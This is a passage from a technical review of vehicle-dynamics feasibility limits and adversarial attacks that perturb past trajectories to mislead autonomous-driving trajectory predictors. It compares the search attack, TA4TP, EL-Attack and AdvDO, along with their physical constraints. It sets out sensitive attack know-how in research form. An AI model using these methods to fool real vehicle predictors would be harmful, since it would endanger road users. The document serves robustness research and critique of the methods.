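Suppose a car rolls forwards at 1 m/s and then backwards at 1 m/s, so two successive half-second displacements are +0.5 m and −0.5 m. The plain inverse gives a constant speed and a heading that turns by π radians. The curvature is π/(1 × 0.5) = 6.3 per metre, a turning radius of 16 cm.

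Schumann and colleagues' 90° rule prevents this by giving each step a direction sign D, which is 1 for forwards and −1 for backwards. D multiplies both the speed and the displacement used to calculate the heading. In the example, D is −1, so the speed goes from 1 to −1 m/s and the heading doesn't change. The curvature is zero and the acceleration is −4 m/s², which means the car brakes firmly and then reverses.

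Schumann and colleagues' printed formula also multiplies D by the sign of the previous speed. Taken literally, this would treat a reversing car as driving forward at its second reversing step, with its heading turned around, so it is probably a slip.

*Accuracy Evaluation of a Lightweight Analytic Vehicle Dynamics Model for Maneuver Planning* (Ziehn, Ruf and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar sign for reverse gear. When a car stops, the method compares its headings just before and just after the stop. If they match, the car keeps that heading throughout the stop. If they differ, the car must have turned on the spot, which ordinary road vehicles can't do.

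### What limits a real car

The engine limits how fast a car can gain speed. Polack and colleagues let their planner choose accelerations from −8 to +6 m/s². The upper figure is high, since the electric hatchback that Ziehn and colleagues drove never exceeded 3.2 m/s² forwards. The limit also falls as speed rises, because power equals force times speed, so the same power provides less force at higher speeds. A 1,600 kg car with 100 kW at the wheels can accelerate at no more than 2.1 m/s² when travelling at 30 m/s.

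Steering has a maximum angle and a maximum rate. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) converts the turning circle of a real car, measured at the outer front wheel, into a bicycle-model radius of 4.79 m, or a curvature of 0.21 per metre. Polack and colleagues' planner limits the steering rate to 0.5 radians per second. At that rate, a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase takes one second to steer from straight ahead to a 5 m radius, and two seconds to steer from full left to full right. The simplified model does not track the steering angle, so it can go from full left to full right between two samples a tenth of a second apart.

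The fourth limit is tyre grip. A tyre can push sideways, forwards or backwards with a total force of at most μ times the weight on it, where μ is the friction coefficient. The car's total horizontal acceleration therefore can't exceed about μg, where g = 9.8 m/s². That limit is about 9 m/s² on dry asphalt and perhaps 2 to 3 m/s² on packed snow.

Later attacks borrowed their limits from *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021), which changed the future paths of nearby vehicles to make whole driving systems fail. The table compares these limits with rough figures for a car on a dry road.

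| Quantity | Limit in AdvSim | What a car can do |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | ±0.2 per metre | About ±0.2 per metre |
| Change of curvature | 0.05 per metre per second, if the time unit is a second | About 0.18 near straight ahead |
| Acceleration | ±2 m/s² | About +3 and −9 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration | ±3 m/s² | About ±9 m/s² |

Only the curvature limit is close to what a car can physically do. The other limits are nearer to comfortable driving and would exclude an emergency stop. Wang and colleagues also let the starting state change by up to 5 m, 5 m/s and 45°. For each vehicle, they sampled 200,000 paths and discarded those that hit another road user or left the road. They then replaced each path their search proposed with the nearest remaining sample.

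### Why separate limits on acceleration and curvature are not enough

A car on a curve turns its heading at a rate of vκ radians per second. Its velocity has length v, so the tip of the velocity arrow moves sideways at v times vκ. The sideways acceleration is therefore

sideways acceleration = v²κ

At 15 m/s, the permitted curvature of 0.2 per metre requires a lateral acceleration of 15² × 0.2 = 45 m/s², five times the 9 m/s² that dry tyres can provide. The largest curvature a vehicle could follow at that speed is 9/15² = 0.04 per metre, a radius of 25 m.

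| Speed | Sideways acceleration at κ = 0.2 | Largest curvature with 9 m/s² of grip | Largest curvature under AdvSim's 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5 m/s² | 0.2 (steering limit) | 0.12 |
| 10 m/s | 20 m/s² | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 15 m/s | 45 m/s² | 0.04 | 0.013 |
| 30 m/s | 180 m/s² | 0.01 | 0.003 |

The steering angle is the tighter limit only below about 6.7 m/s (24 km/h). *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) likewise notes that friction is usually the limiting factor at higher speeds.

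AdvSim limits sideways acceleration, but some later work does not. Cao and colleagues say that they use AdvSim's values, but their penalty covers only heading, speed, forward acceleration and curvature. Schumann and colleagues limit only forward acceleration and curvature, and they keep each curvature within 0.05 per metre of the original. On a straight road, that second curvature limit alone guarantees grip only at speeds below 13 m/s.

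Keeping a history close to the original does not solve this. Suppose a car drives straight at 15 m/s, with samples a tenth of a second apart. The attacker sets κ to 0.2 for one step and −0.2 for the next. The heading goes to 0.3 rad and back to zero, and the car moves 1.5 × sin 0.3 = 0.44 m to the left in a single step, then continues straight, parallel to its old line. No car could make this move, even though the acceleration input is zero throughout, both curvatures are legal and every position lies within half a metre of the original.

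Braking makes the problem worse, because the tyres share one supply of grip between braking and turning. The simplest rule for combining them is the friction circle:

a² + (v²κ)² ≤ (μg)²

With 9 m/s² of grip, a car braking at 8 m/s² has √(81 − 64) = 4.1 m/s² left for turning. At 15 m/s, its tightest possible turn widens from a radius of 25 m to 55 m. A checker that compared braking and turning separately with the 9 m/s² limit would allow a combined 12.7 m/s². AdvSim's two acceleration limits together allow 3.6 m/s², which is well within the available grip on a dry road but exceeds it on packed snow.

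The real boundary is only roughly a circle. *Sampling-Based Motion Planning with Online Racing Line Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses a shape that can vary between a rhombus and an ellipse, fitted to a detailed vehicle model. If the shape were a rhombus with a limit of 9 m/s² for pure braking and for pure turning, the car braking at 8 m/s² would have only 1 m/s² left for turning. The method also assumes steady cornering at each moment, so it ignores the brief period when the car's weight shifts between its wheels.

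### Where the kinematic model stops being valid

The most widely cited limit comes from a 2017 simulation study by Polack and colleagues, described in their 2018 paper. They asked what steering angle a car needs to follow a curve of fixed radius. In the bicycle model, this angle is the same at every speed. In a detailed simulation that included tyre forces and body lean, the angle matched the bicycle model's only while the sideways acceleration stayed below 0.5μg, or about 4.4 m/s² on dry asphalt.

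The inverse model fits real driving reasonably well. Ziehn and colleagues fed it precise satellite positions from their hatchback and compared the results with readings from the car's own sensors. On a test track, with sideways accelerations above 7.5 m/s², the estimated steering angle was mostly accurate, but it was more than 5% too small in two stretches of hard cornering, where the front tyres were probably sliding outwards. On a motorway interchange, the average error was 2.8° at the steering wheel.

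The forward direction was less accurate. When Ziehn and colleagues computed the car's path from its recorded steering and speed, the computed paths for eight example runs of 580 to 767 m ended between 10 and 167 m from the true position. Small errors in steering or speed make the computed heading slightly wrong, which shifts every later position. A history lasts only a few seconds, so these errors have much less time to grow.

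Vehicle models that include tyre forces can still be less accurate in harder driving. *Model Validity in Observers* (Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle, 2025) tested four such models against an Audi estate car that reached a sideways acceleration of 10.1 m/s². The tests restarted each model from the car's true state every 0.02 s, so errors could not build up. The mean error in sideways speed was still 31 to 90% larger in drives that exceeded 0.5g than in gentler ones.

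A path can be feasible beyond the 0.5μg limit, as the Audi showed by driving at twice that. Beyond the limit, however, the steering angle no longer predicts the path, and the body may point away from the direction of travel. The formula v²κ describes the path itself, so it still works when the tyres slip. A grip check based on accurate positions therefore remains useful up to the limit of grip, but a check on steering angle or steering rate becomes doubtful much earlier.

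### What the road, the load and the vehicle change

A list of past positions does not include the friction coefficient μ, so the analyst has to assume a value. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* suggests always underestimating friction, which is the safe choice for a car planning its own path. When testing a predictor, however, underestimating friction rules out histories that a car could drive, which makes the predictor look more robust than it is. The slope of the road also matters. Ziehn and colleagues suspected that banked ramps explained part of their errors but could not confirm this from their measurements.

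Mass cancels out of the simple grip limit, because a heavier car also presses harder on its tyres. A load still makes the vehicle accelerate more slowly, and a load carried high up can make it tip before it slides. A vehicle tips roughly when its lateral acceleration v²κ exceeds g·w/(2h), where w is the distance between its left and right wheels and h is the height of its centre of mass. For a car with w = 1.5 m and h = 0.55 m, that limit is about 13 m/s², more than its tyres can hold, so it slides first. A lorry with w and h both 2 m tips at 4.9 m/s², about half of what its tyres might hold.

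Longer vehicles also turn less tightly, since doubling the wheelbase halves the curvature at the same steering angle. Ziehn and colleagues called for tests on trucks and coaches, some of which have several steered axles. The bicycle model fits bicycles and scooters worst because it leaves out the leaning and sideways slip that *GM3* (2025) sets out to model. One set of limits for every road user in a dataset will be too loose for some and too strict for others.

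### Three questions about a history

A history can be called feasible if some drivable path passes through its samples, if the path estimated from those samples is drivable, or if an ordinary driver would drive such a path. These criteria can give different answers. For example, tracking errors may make the estimated path undrivable even when the actual drive was ordinary.

An attacker could produce the samples if and only if a vehicle could drive some path through them. Reachability analysis checks whether such a path exists. It starts with every speed and heading the vehicle could have at the first sample and computes every state that the allowed inputs can lead to by the next one. It then keeps only the states at the recorded position and repeats the calculation from those states. If no states remain at some sample, no such path exists.

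In the previous section's example, the car is at 0, 5, 12 and 17 m at half-second intervals, and its acceleration and braking are limited to 8 m/s². It must average 10 m/s over the first 5 m, so it can reach the second sample at anywhere from 8 to 12 m/s. To cover the next 7 m in half a second, it must start at 12 m/s or more. It must therefore pass the second sample at exactly 12 m/s and accelerate fully, reaching the third at 16 m/s. Even under full braking, it would then travel 7 m in the next half second, but the last sample is only 5 m away, so the car could not have driven this history within the limit.

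With steering included, the state has four dimensions and the reachable sets have complicated shapes, so a computer has to approximate them. *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023) does this for planning, with a friction circle and limits on acceleration and steering angle. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) takes a related approach, using optimization to determine whether a vehicle could still have avoided a collision. It replaces the friction circle with twelve straight-line limits to make the search easier. An analyst could use either method on a history, but would need to allow a margin for tracking error at each sample, because requiring an exact match would reject many genuine drives.

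| Question | Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does some feasible path fit the samples? | Second differences of exact positions | Nothing definite | No path within the acceleration limit fits |
| | Search for one path that fits | A feasible path exists | Nothing definite, as the search may have missed one |
| | Reachable sets made slightly too large | Nothing definite | No feasible path exists |
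| Is the estimated path feasible? | Inverse model, then limits and the friction circle | This estimate is drivable | This estimate is not drivable, though another might be |
| Would an ordinary driver drive it? | Comparison with recorded driving, or human judges | It resembles normal driving | It is unusual, but perhaps drivable |

The dense-path search of Cao and colleagues belongs in the second row. A successful search produces an actual candidate path, but without a grip limit, that path may still be impossible to drive at speed.

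Most practical checks test an estimated path. *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) joins predicted positions with smooth curves and counts a path as infeasible if its turning radius falls below 3 m anywhere. This is lenient, since a regular saloon car needs a radius of 4.5 to 6 m. The check also ignores speed and acceleration, so a path driven at 15 m/s could pass while requiring a sideways acceleration of 75 m/s². Even so, at least 16.5% of the forecasts from ordinary learned predictors failed. *VehDyn* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate driving, instead reports the share of frames during manoeuvres in which the recovered acceleration is within the limit set by the road's friction.

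Whether a driver would normally drive a path depends more on habit than on physics. AdvSim's acceleration limits of 2 and 3 m/s² mostly test for normal driving, as does its removal of paths that leave the road. The limits may be somewhat strict even for this, since Ziehn and colleagues reached 6 m/s² sideways in deliberately brisk driving on public roads. Cao and colleagues instead showed five licensed drivers 50 adversarial paths drawn on a map. On average, the drivers judged that about two of the paths broke traffic rules. People can spot a car in the wrong lane on a map, but they probably can't tell whether a bend requires 5 m/s² or 15.

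## Attacks that change recorded positions directly

A position attack changes the attacking vehicle's recorded coordinates, so a separate step has to keep the resulting history drivable. Some attacks check the history in every round of the search, and others repair it afterwards. One recent attack checks it only after the search has finished.

### How the search attack works

Zhang and colleagues derived their limits on movement from the test set. For every recorded path, they computed speed, as well as acceleration and jerk both along and across the direction of travel. An adversarial history passes if each quantity stays within three standard deviations of its mean, a range that covers about 99.7% of a normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues also checked by hand that the limits were physically reasonable.

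The attack, which later papers call "search", starts from a random perturbation and repeats four steps:

1. Add the perturbation to the recorded positions and recompute speed, acceleration and jerk.
2. If any position has moved more than 1 m, or any quantity breaks its limit, multiply the whole perturbation by a factor θ. Choose the largest θ between 0 and 1 that makes the history pass.
3. Run the predictor on the result and measure the error.
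4. Change the perturbation in the direction that increases the error.

The white-box version does this for up to 100 rounds, and the black-box version applies the same θ rule to each of its candidates. The check also covers three unchanged positions on either side of the perturbed part, so that the perturbed and unchanged parts join smoothly.

Suppose a car in nuScenes drives straight at a steady speed, and the search moves its four past positions 13, 36, 26 and 13 cm to the left. The largest sideways jerk comes from the unchanged position just before the history and the first three shifted ones:

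(26 − 3 × 36 + 3 × 13 − 0) cm / (0.5 s)³ = −3.4 m/s³

The limit is 1.07 m/s³, so θ is 0.31 and the shifts shrink to 4, 11, 8 and 4 cm. If the second position had moved 26 cm instead of 36, the largest jerk would have been 1.04 m/s³ and the perturbation would not have been scaled down.

### What the limits allow

Zhang and colleagues' limits differ widely between datasets.

| Dataset | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration along path (m/s²) | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk along path (m/s³) | Sideways jerk (m/s³) |
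|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape | 21.1 | 9.91 | 1.91 | 16.8 | 3.15 |
| NGSIM | 20.8 | 1.46 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 0.93 |
| nuScenes | 17.2 | 2.55 | 0.94 | 3.91 | 1.07 |

In nuScenes, the jerk limits are tighter than the 1 m limit on position. For the car in the example, they prevent any position from moving more than 27 cm sideways or 98 cm along the road, however the other three are moved. In NGSIM, where positions are 0.2 s apart, moving a single position sideways by more than 2.5 mm breaks the jerk limit if its neighbours don't move, so only smooth changes spread over many positions can be large. Apolloscape has looser limits and a longer history than nuScenes, so a smooth sideways drift can reach the full 1 m.

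The nuScenes limits together allow a total acceleration of up to 2.7 m/s², less than a third of what tyres can provide on a dry road, so an emergency stop would fail the check. Zhang and colleagues intended this because they required the attacking vehicle to drive normally.

### How much the errors rose

Zhang and colleagues attacked three predictors on 100 scenes from each of the three datasets. On average, ADE rose by 167% and FDE by 150%. The average hides large differences, as the ADE before and after the attack shows:

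| Predictor | Apolloscape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 m | 7.29 → 9.24 m | 5.46 → 8.32 m |
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 m | 5.44 → 7.05 m | 5.28 → 7.83 m |
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 → 7.11 m | 2.31 → 9.64 m | 5.31 → 8.73 m |
| Trajectron++ with map | – | – | 2.69 → 6.81 m |

The error of GRIP++ on NGSIM rose by only 27%, while that of Trajectron++ on Apolloscape rose more than fivefold. The loose Apolloscape limits may explain part of this difference, but the error of Trajectron++ also roughly quadrupled on NGSIM, where the limits were tight. FQA was more robust than Trajectron++ on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to FQA relying on the last two positions, which makes changes to earlier ones ineffective.

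In 62% of attacks, the forecast moved by more than half a lane width on average in the direction the attacker wanted. On Apolloscape alone, the share was 54%, and it fell to 27% when positions could move by at most 0.2 m. With the 0.2 m limit, ADE rose by 86% and FDE by 80%, compared with 239% and 206% with the 1 m limit.

An attacker who wants to mislead the predictor for longer has less freedom, because the same positions appear in several successive histories. When one path had to mislead every forecast over three seconds, the attack raised ADE on Apolloscape by 142% instead of 239%.

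The attacker does not seem to need the other road users' true future paths. In 75 Apolloscape scenes, Zhang and colleagues replaced those paths with GRIP++ forecasts when computing the attack, and the resulting errors were still 95% as large. The attacking vehicle's own apparent motion matters most, and removing half or all of the surrounding traffic made no clear difference.

### The dispute over dataset statistics

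Cao and colleagues argue that dataset statistics are too coarse to keep a history realistic, citing an impossible acceleration of over 20 m/s² in nuScenes. But Zhang and colleagues set their limits three standard deviations from the mean rather than at the maximum, which excludes such outliers. Their nuScenes limit was 2.55 m/s², so if the mean is close to zero, the 20 m/s² value is more than 20 standard deviations away from it.

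If the original history is an outlier that already breaks a limit, no value of θ can help, because even θ = 0 only restores that history.

The objection is much stronger for Apolloscape. Its limit of 9.91 m/s² is about the maximum for a sports car. An ordinary car can speed up at only a third of that rate, and its hardest braking on dry asphalt is slightly below it. The limit implies a standard deviation in acceleration of about 3.3 m/s². At 2 Hz, independent position errors of 34 cm along the road would produce that spread, so the limit may reflect tracking error more than driving. Zhang and colleagues used Apolloscape for most of their further analysis, including the 0.2 m test and the three-second attack.

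The NGSIM limit of 1.46 m/s², set at three standard deviations, is too low if anything. In two of the published NGSIM files, about a tenth of accelerations exceed 3 m/s², so three standard deviations of that data would be more than 1.46 m/s². Zhang and colleagues must have computed their limit from smoother data.

Cao and colleagues' second criticism is that the attack has no curvature limit. In their tests on nuScenes, 9 to 19% of the search attack's histories exceeded a curvature limit, and one turned nearly 90 degrees within a short distance. The criticism is correct, but the missing limit matters only at low speed. Sideways acceleration is speed squared times curvature (v²κ), so limiting it to 0.94 m/s² keeps curvature below 0.2 per metre whenever the car travels faster than 2.2 m/s, or about 8 km/h. At 1 m/s, the same limit permits a turning radius of 1.1 m, which is too tight for any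 ordinary car. If Cao and colleagues used the published limits, nearly all of the violations must have come from vehicles moving at walking pace.

Above that speed, Zhang and colleagues' sideways limit rules out turns that would exceed the tyres' grip, which a curvature limit cannot do. When Cao and colleagues reran the attack with different limits, including one on curvature, the attack hardly raised the error. This result is as much evidence about the new limits as about the old ones.

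In a second replication, Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) reimplemented the search attack for *SA-Attack* and found that about 10% of its histories required accelerations above 6 m/s². They compared the two attacks' effectiveness on nuScenes. If the acceleration figures also come from nuScenes, the reimplementation can't have enforced the published limits on every history, because those limits allow a total acceleration of at most 2.7 m/s². The finding would then be weak evidence about the original attack.

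### Steering the forecast towards a chosen path

The search attack makes the forecast as wrong as possible, but an attacker may want a specific mistake. Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, let the attacker draw the desired forecast. Their method, TA4TP, looks for the perturbation that minimizes

J = Σ w(t) · ‖ŷ(t) − z(t)‖, summed over t = 1, …, T

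where z(t) is the desired position at step t. The weights w(t) add up to 1 and grow with time, so that the end of the forecast counts most. In one of their examples, the attacker makes another car's predictor forecast that the attacking vehicle will speed up and squeeze in between two cars.

TA4TP states the physical requirements as constraints on this optimization but keeps Zhang and colleagues' limits (1 m per position and three standard deviations for the rest). The main change is that each position gets its own scaling factor, so one shift that breaks a limit no longer forces the attack to shrink all the others. However, scaling neighbouring shifts differently changes the shape of the path. If two neighbouring positions have both moved 40 cm to the left and the attack scales one shift back to 10 cm, the path gains a kink and the acceleration may rise. The attack therefore has to choose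 the factors together.

On Apolloscape and nuScenes, the desired forecasts differed from the true futures by 0.9 to 2.7 m on average. The attack brought the actual forecasts to within 0.03 to 0.28 m of the desired ones, while random noise of up to 2% of the distance between positions left them 1.0 to 2.3 m away. The attack failed on a desired forecast that was much faster than the original movement. Tan and colleagues note that such a forecast would require looser physical limits.

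Computing one attack took 13 to 162 seconds, or 4 to 39 seconds with a tenth of the rounds and somewhat larger errors. That is too slow to do in traffic, so Tan and colleagues suggest preparing a library of adversarial histories in advance. They also list dynamically feasible histories as future work, so they evidently did not think the borrowed limits guaranteed feasibility.

### Repairing the path after the search

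Yin and colleagues first search for a path that misleads the predictor, then make it drivable. The search starts from 20 random perturbations and moves each position by up to 1 m, with no limit on acceleration or jerk, so the resulting reference path may be impossible to drive. They attach a true position to each end of the reference path so that the drivable path will rejoin the original.

In the second stage, a simulated car follows the reference path by pure pursuit, a steering rule that always aims at a point some distance ahead. If p is that distance and d is how far the point lies to the side of the car's current heading, the rule asks for a curvature of

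κ = 2d / p²

A vehicle model limits how quickly the car's path can change to this curvature. The car advances in arcs 20 cm long, and the curvature changes steadily along each arc. The car therefore can't switch instantly from full left to full right, which the simplified bicycle model allows.

Yin and colleagues set p to twice the average speed v. With speed in metres per second, the requested sideways acceleration becomes

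v²κ = v² · 2d / (2v)² = d/2

so a point 1 m to the side calls for 0.5 m/s² at any speed. The rule adapts to speed as intended, and it is very gentle. The aiming point is also two seconds ahead, while a nuScenes history lasts only 1.5 seconds, so the car probably cuts across most of the small wiggles that the first stage found.

Acceleration in the resulting histories never exceeded 1.8 m/s², yet ADE still rose by 120% and FDE by 82% on average across five combinations of predictor and dataset. These figures can't be compared directly with Zhang and colleagues' 167% and 150%, because Yin and colleagues compare the average error before and after the attack. Calculated the same way, the rise in ADE in Zhang and colleagues' results is 97%.

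Some of the effect may come from the repair itself. The last step samples the new path at equal intervals. If these are equal distances, the simulated car travels at a constant speed even where the original car was braking. Suppose a car slows steadily from 10 to 4 m/s over 1.5 seconds. Its positions every half second are 0, 4.5, 8 and 10.5 m. Equal spacing changes them to 0, 3.5, 7 and 10.5 m, which removes the braking. A forecast of steady driving fits this altered history, but its error against the true future will be large.

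Fan, Wang and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Attack on Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles with Generative Adversarial Networks*, also repair the path at the end, but they generate it using two networks trained against each other. The generator produces adversarial histories, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from recorded driving. According to Schumann and colleagues, an optimizer then looks for the bicycle-model inputs whose path is closest to the generated one. Fan and colleagues report a stronger attack than an earlier method on three public datasets.

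Both methods return a path produced by a vehicle model, which is better evidence of realism than a list of positions that passed a few checks, but the path is only as realistic as the limits in the model. The repair can also weaken the attack, because it approximates the shape of the misleading path without checking whether the predictor is still wrong.

### Learning realism from recorded driving

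*EL-Attack*, by Bai, Tian and colleagues, relies on a trained network for realism throughout. It uses an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. One number describes spacing in time along the road, three describe whether the vehicle is going straight, left or right, and the rest cover anything else that matters. The attack adds noise to the compressed numbers and decodes them into a new history. Training rewards the network for staying close to the original history, making the forecast wrong, and pulling the forecast towards a point in front of the ego vehicle.

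A discriminator keeps the compressed numbers close to chosen statistical distributions, which should make the decoded histories look like recorded ones. It does not check the path itself, and the method has no step that rejects a history whose acceleration or curvature exceeds a limit. Of the three questions about feasibility, the method addresses whether the driving looks ordinary.

Bai and colleagues report success rates of 89% against the predictor VectorNet and 88% against TNT on the Argoverse dataset, with no violations of physical limits, though they do not give the limits. For the search attack, they report violations in 62% of cases against VectorNet and 15% against TNT. Their comparison is hard to trust because six of the error figures for the older attacks match, to two decimal places, figures that Cao and colleagues published for other predictors on nuScenes.

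Another test compared one adversarial history with 1,000 recorded ones. Only one recorded history fell into the most similar group, and Bai and colleagues take it as evidence that the adversarial history is plausible. Similarity to a recorded drive is weak evidence of feasibility, since moving a single position by 10 cm can make a history sampled at 10 Hz impossible to drive.

### Searching without physical limits

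Li and colleagues drop the physical limits from the search altogether. They argue that a history close enough to a real one will be realistic without them. The search looks for the smallest perturbation that keeps the forecast error above a chosen threshold:

1. Sample random perturbations until one produces a large enough error.
2. Move the history towards the original until the error is only just above the threshold.
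3. Take a random sideways step, at right angles to the line that leads back to the original. If the error falls below the threshold, shorten the step by 5% and try again.
4. Take a step towards the original. If the error falls below the threshold, shorten this step by 10% and try again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the steps towards the original become negligible or the search reaches 1,000 rounds.

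The third step lets the search move along the boundary, where the error equals the threshold, to places that lie closer to the original.

The toy predictor from the start of this report shows how this works. Its forecast is 2b − a, where a and b are the last two sideways positions, and the attacker now wants a forecast at least 1 m to the left. A random start at (a, b) = (−2, 0.5) gives a forecast of 3 m. Moving straight towards the original, (0, 0), reaches the boundary, where the forecast is exactly 1 m, at (−0.67, 0.17), which is 0.69 m from the original. Steps along the boundary then lead to the point closest to the original, (−0.2, 0.4), which is 0.45 m away.

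Li and colleagues tested their method on 100 scenes from each of two datasets. In one set of tests, they tried to make one manoeuvre look like another by shifting the forecast at least 2 m sideways or 3 m lengthwise. In the other, they tried to raise the ADE or FDE above a threshold.

| Predictor and dataset | Manoeuvre attacks that succeeded | ADE before and after | Reported size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
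| GRIP++, nuScenes | 81% | 4.34 → 8.27 m | 0.21 m |
| GRIP++, Apolloscape | 76% | 1.66 → 4.68 m | 0.29 m |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 78% | 3.84 → 8.15 m | 0.12 m |
| Trajectron++, Apolloscape | 80% | 1.00 → 4.23 m | 0.36 m |
| Trajectron++ with map, nuScenes | 41% | 1.99 → 4.05 m | 0.45 m |

ADE rose by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2, but the attacker largely set the size of this increase in advance, because the search is designed to finish just above a chosen threshold (7.5 m for nuScenes and 3.5 m for Apolloscape). The last row is an exception, since 4.05 m is well below 7.5 m. Either the search often failed against the predictor with a map, or Li and colleagues used a lower threshold there.

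The method minimizes the size of the change, so the reported size is the more informative result. Li and colleagues call it a mean squared error but give it in metres. If the true unit is square metres, the typical shift is 0.35 to 0.67 m. In either unit the figure is an average, so single positions may have moved further.

### Does staying close keep a path drivable?

An attack counted as successful only if the finished history also passed the vehicle model from Yin and colleagues' work, so physical limits affected the result but did not guide the search. Li and colleagues do not separate the attacks that failed this check from those that never produced a large enough error. But once the search has found a starting point, it never accepts a history whose error is below the threshold, so most failures after that point must be histories that did not pass the vehicle model. If finding a starting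 point was usually easy, then staying close to the recorded path failed to keep the history drivable in roughly a fifth of cases for the predictors without a map.

The toy example suggests why. The closest misleading history moves one position right and the next one left, because a zigzag shifts this predictor's forecast furthest for its size. If the position before a was 0, the car goes from 0 to −0.2 to 0.4 m, which requires a sideways acceleration of at least

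(0.4 + 2 × 0.2 + 0) / Δt² = 0.8 / Δt²

This acceleration is 3.2 m/s² at 2 Hz, which a car can manage on a dry road, but 80 m/s² at 10 Hz, which it can't. Minimizing distance doesn't discourage zigzags, and may well favour them if the predictor extrapolates recent movement.

Li and colleagues tested on two datasets, both sampled at 2 Hz, where small shifts in position add little acceleration. So the argument that staying close to the recorded positions keeps a history realistic has support only at the sampling rate most favorable to it.

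### Whether fixed limits trap the search

Li and colleagues also argue that fixed limits weaken an attack. They say the limits divide the space of histories into regions with hard edges, and the search gets stuck at a local optimum, a point that no small step improves even though better points exist elsewhere. Yin and colleagues make the same argument for searching without the limits first.

The limits themselves are unlikely to be why a search gets stuck. For a car driving roughly straight, each limit on sideways acceleration or jerk is a linear inequality in the shifts. The perturbations that satisfy all the limits therefore form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two allowed perturbations is also allowed. This means the limits don't split the allowed perturbations into separate regions. A search can still get stuck because of the predictor's error surface,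 but removing the limits would not fix that.

The θ rule is a more plausible cause. In the earlier example, one position was shifted 10 cm too far, so the attack shrank all four shifts by 69%. A true projection would have moved to the nearest allowed perturbation, at most 10 cm away. The search attack may therefore leave much of its allowed movement unused. Using a true projection would fix this while keeping the limits.

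The experiments do not settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues' white-box and black-box attacks were about equally strong, which would be surprising if both often got stuck in poor local optima, although both use the θ rule. Yin and colleagues' attack beat the search attack on ADE and FDE, but it also started from 20 random perturbations, a standard remedy for local optima. Li and colleagues compared their method with two other black-box attacks, but confined those attacks to a region whose size came from their own method. Neither Yin's group nor Li's ran the same search with and without physical limits.

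Their other complaint, that one set of fixed limits can't suit both a motorway and a junction, is sounder. At 2 m/s the nuScenes limit on sideways acceleration permits turns that are too tight for the steering, and at 15 m/s it forbids turns that most drivers could make safely. But limits can vary with speed. The steering limit and the friction circle together give a maximum curvature for each speed, and a search can enforce both in every round.

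## Attacks that change acceleration and steering instead of positions

A control attack changes the acceleration and curvature that produce a history, and a vehicle model then computes the positions. Driving limits therefore apply directly to acceleration and curvature, and the path needs no repair afterwards. Cao and colleagues brought this approach to trajectory predictors with AdvDO (adversarial dynamic optimization). AdvDO first turns the sparse history into a dense path, then searches for changes to that path's control inputs that mislead the predictor.

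Changing acceleration and steering instead of positions rules out most zigzags. If the attacker can change the forward acceleration by at most 2 m/s², then after t seconds the car can be at most t² metres ahead of or behind its original position. That is 1 cm after 0.1 s, 25 cm after 0.5 s and 2.25 m after 1.5 s. A position attack with a half-metre limit can shift the car by the full half metre between one sample and the next.

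In AdvSim, Wang and colleagues had already searched over control inputs by testing candidates. AdvDO uses gradients instead. Every step of the bicycle model is differentiable, so the chain rule gives each input's effect on the forecast, even for an input early in the history that changes every later position.

### Stage one: building a dense path

The dense path D starts as straight lines between the recorded positions. The inverse vehicle model converts it into control inputs, and an optimizer adjusts those inputs to minimize

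L_recon = MSE(D, X) + l_dyn

The first term keeps the dense path close to the recorded positions X by penalizing the mean squared distance between them. The second penalizes headings, speeds, accelerations and curvatures outside the vehicle's limits, which come from AdvSim.

Suppose a tracker records a car driving straight at 0, 5, 9.75 and 14.25 m, half a second apart. Interpolating to 10 Hz gives a speed of 10 m/s for the first half second, 9.5 m/s for the next and 9 m/s for the last. Each drop of 0.5 m/s happens within a tenth of a second, which requires an acceleration of −5 m/s². AdvSim's limit is 2 m/s² in either direction, so the optimizer has to spread the braking out. The table shows the speed during each tenth of a second for the interpolated path and for three paths that stay within the limit and also pass exactly through all four samples.

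| Path | 0 to 0.5 s (m/s) | 0.5 to 1 s (m/s) | 1 to 1.5 s (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 9.5, 9.5, 9.5, 9.5, 9.5 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 |
| Steady braking | 10, 10.1, 10.1, 10, 9.8 | 9.7, 9.6, 9.5, 9.4, 9.3 | 9.2, 9.1, 9, 8.9, 8.8 |
| Braking at the end | 10, 10.1, 10.1, 10, 9.8 | 9.6, 9.4, 9.4, 9.5, 9.6 | 9.4, 9.2, 9, 8.8, 8.6 |
| Speeding up at the end | 10, 10.1, 10.1, 10, 9.8 | 9.8, 9.7, 9.5, 9.3, 9.2 | 9, 8.9, 8.9, 9, 9.2 |

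All three paths speed up slightly at the start, which is an artefact. The optimizer adjusts the inputs but keeps the starting state, including its interpolated speed of 10 m/s. A car braking at a constant 1 m/s² through the same points would have started at 10.25 m/s.

Cao and colleagues run a standard optimizer, Adam, for only five steps. Adam changes each input by roughly a preset amount per step, so removing the −5 m/s² spikes in this example would require steps of about 0.6 m/s². They do not report how closely the finished paths fit the samples.

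The reconstruction in stage one cannot accurately reproduce some real drives, and it replaces hard braking with gentler braking. In an earlier example, the car that braked at 8 m/s² was sampled at 0, 4.75, 8 and 11 m, which implies an average acceleration of −6 m/s² around the second sample. Any path within AdvSim's 2 m/s² limit must miss at least one of these samples by 25 cm or more.

### Stage two: changing the inputs

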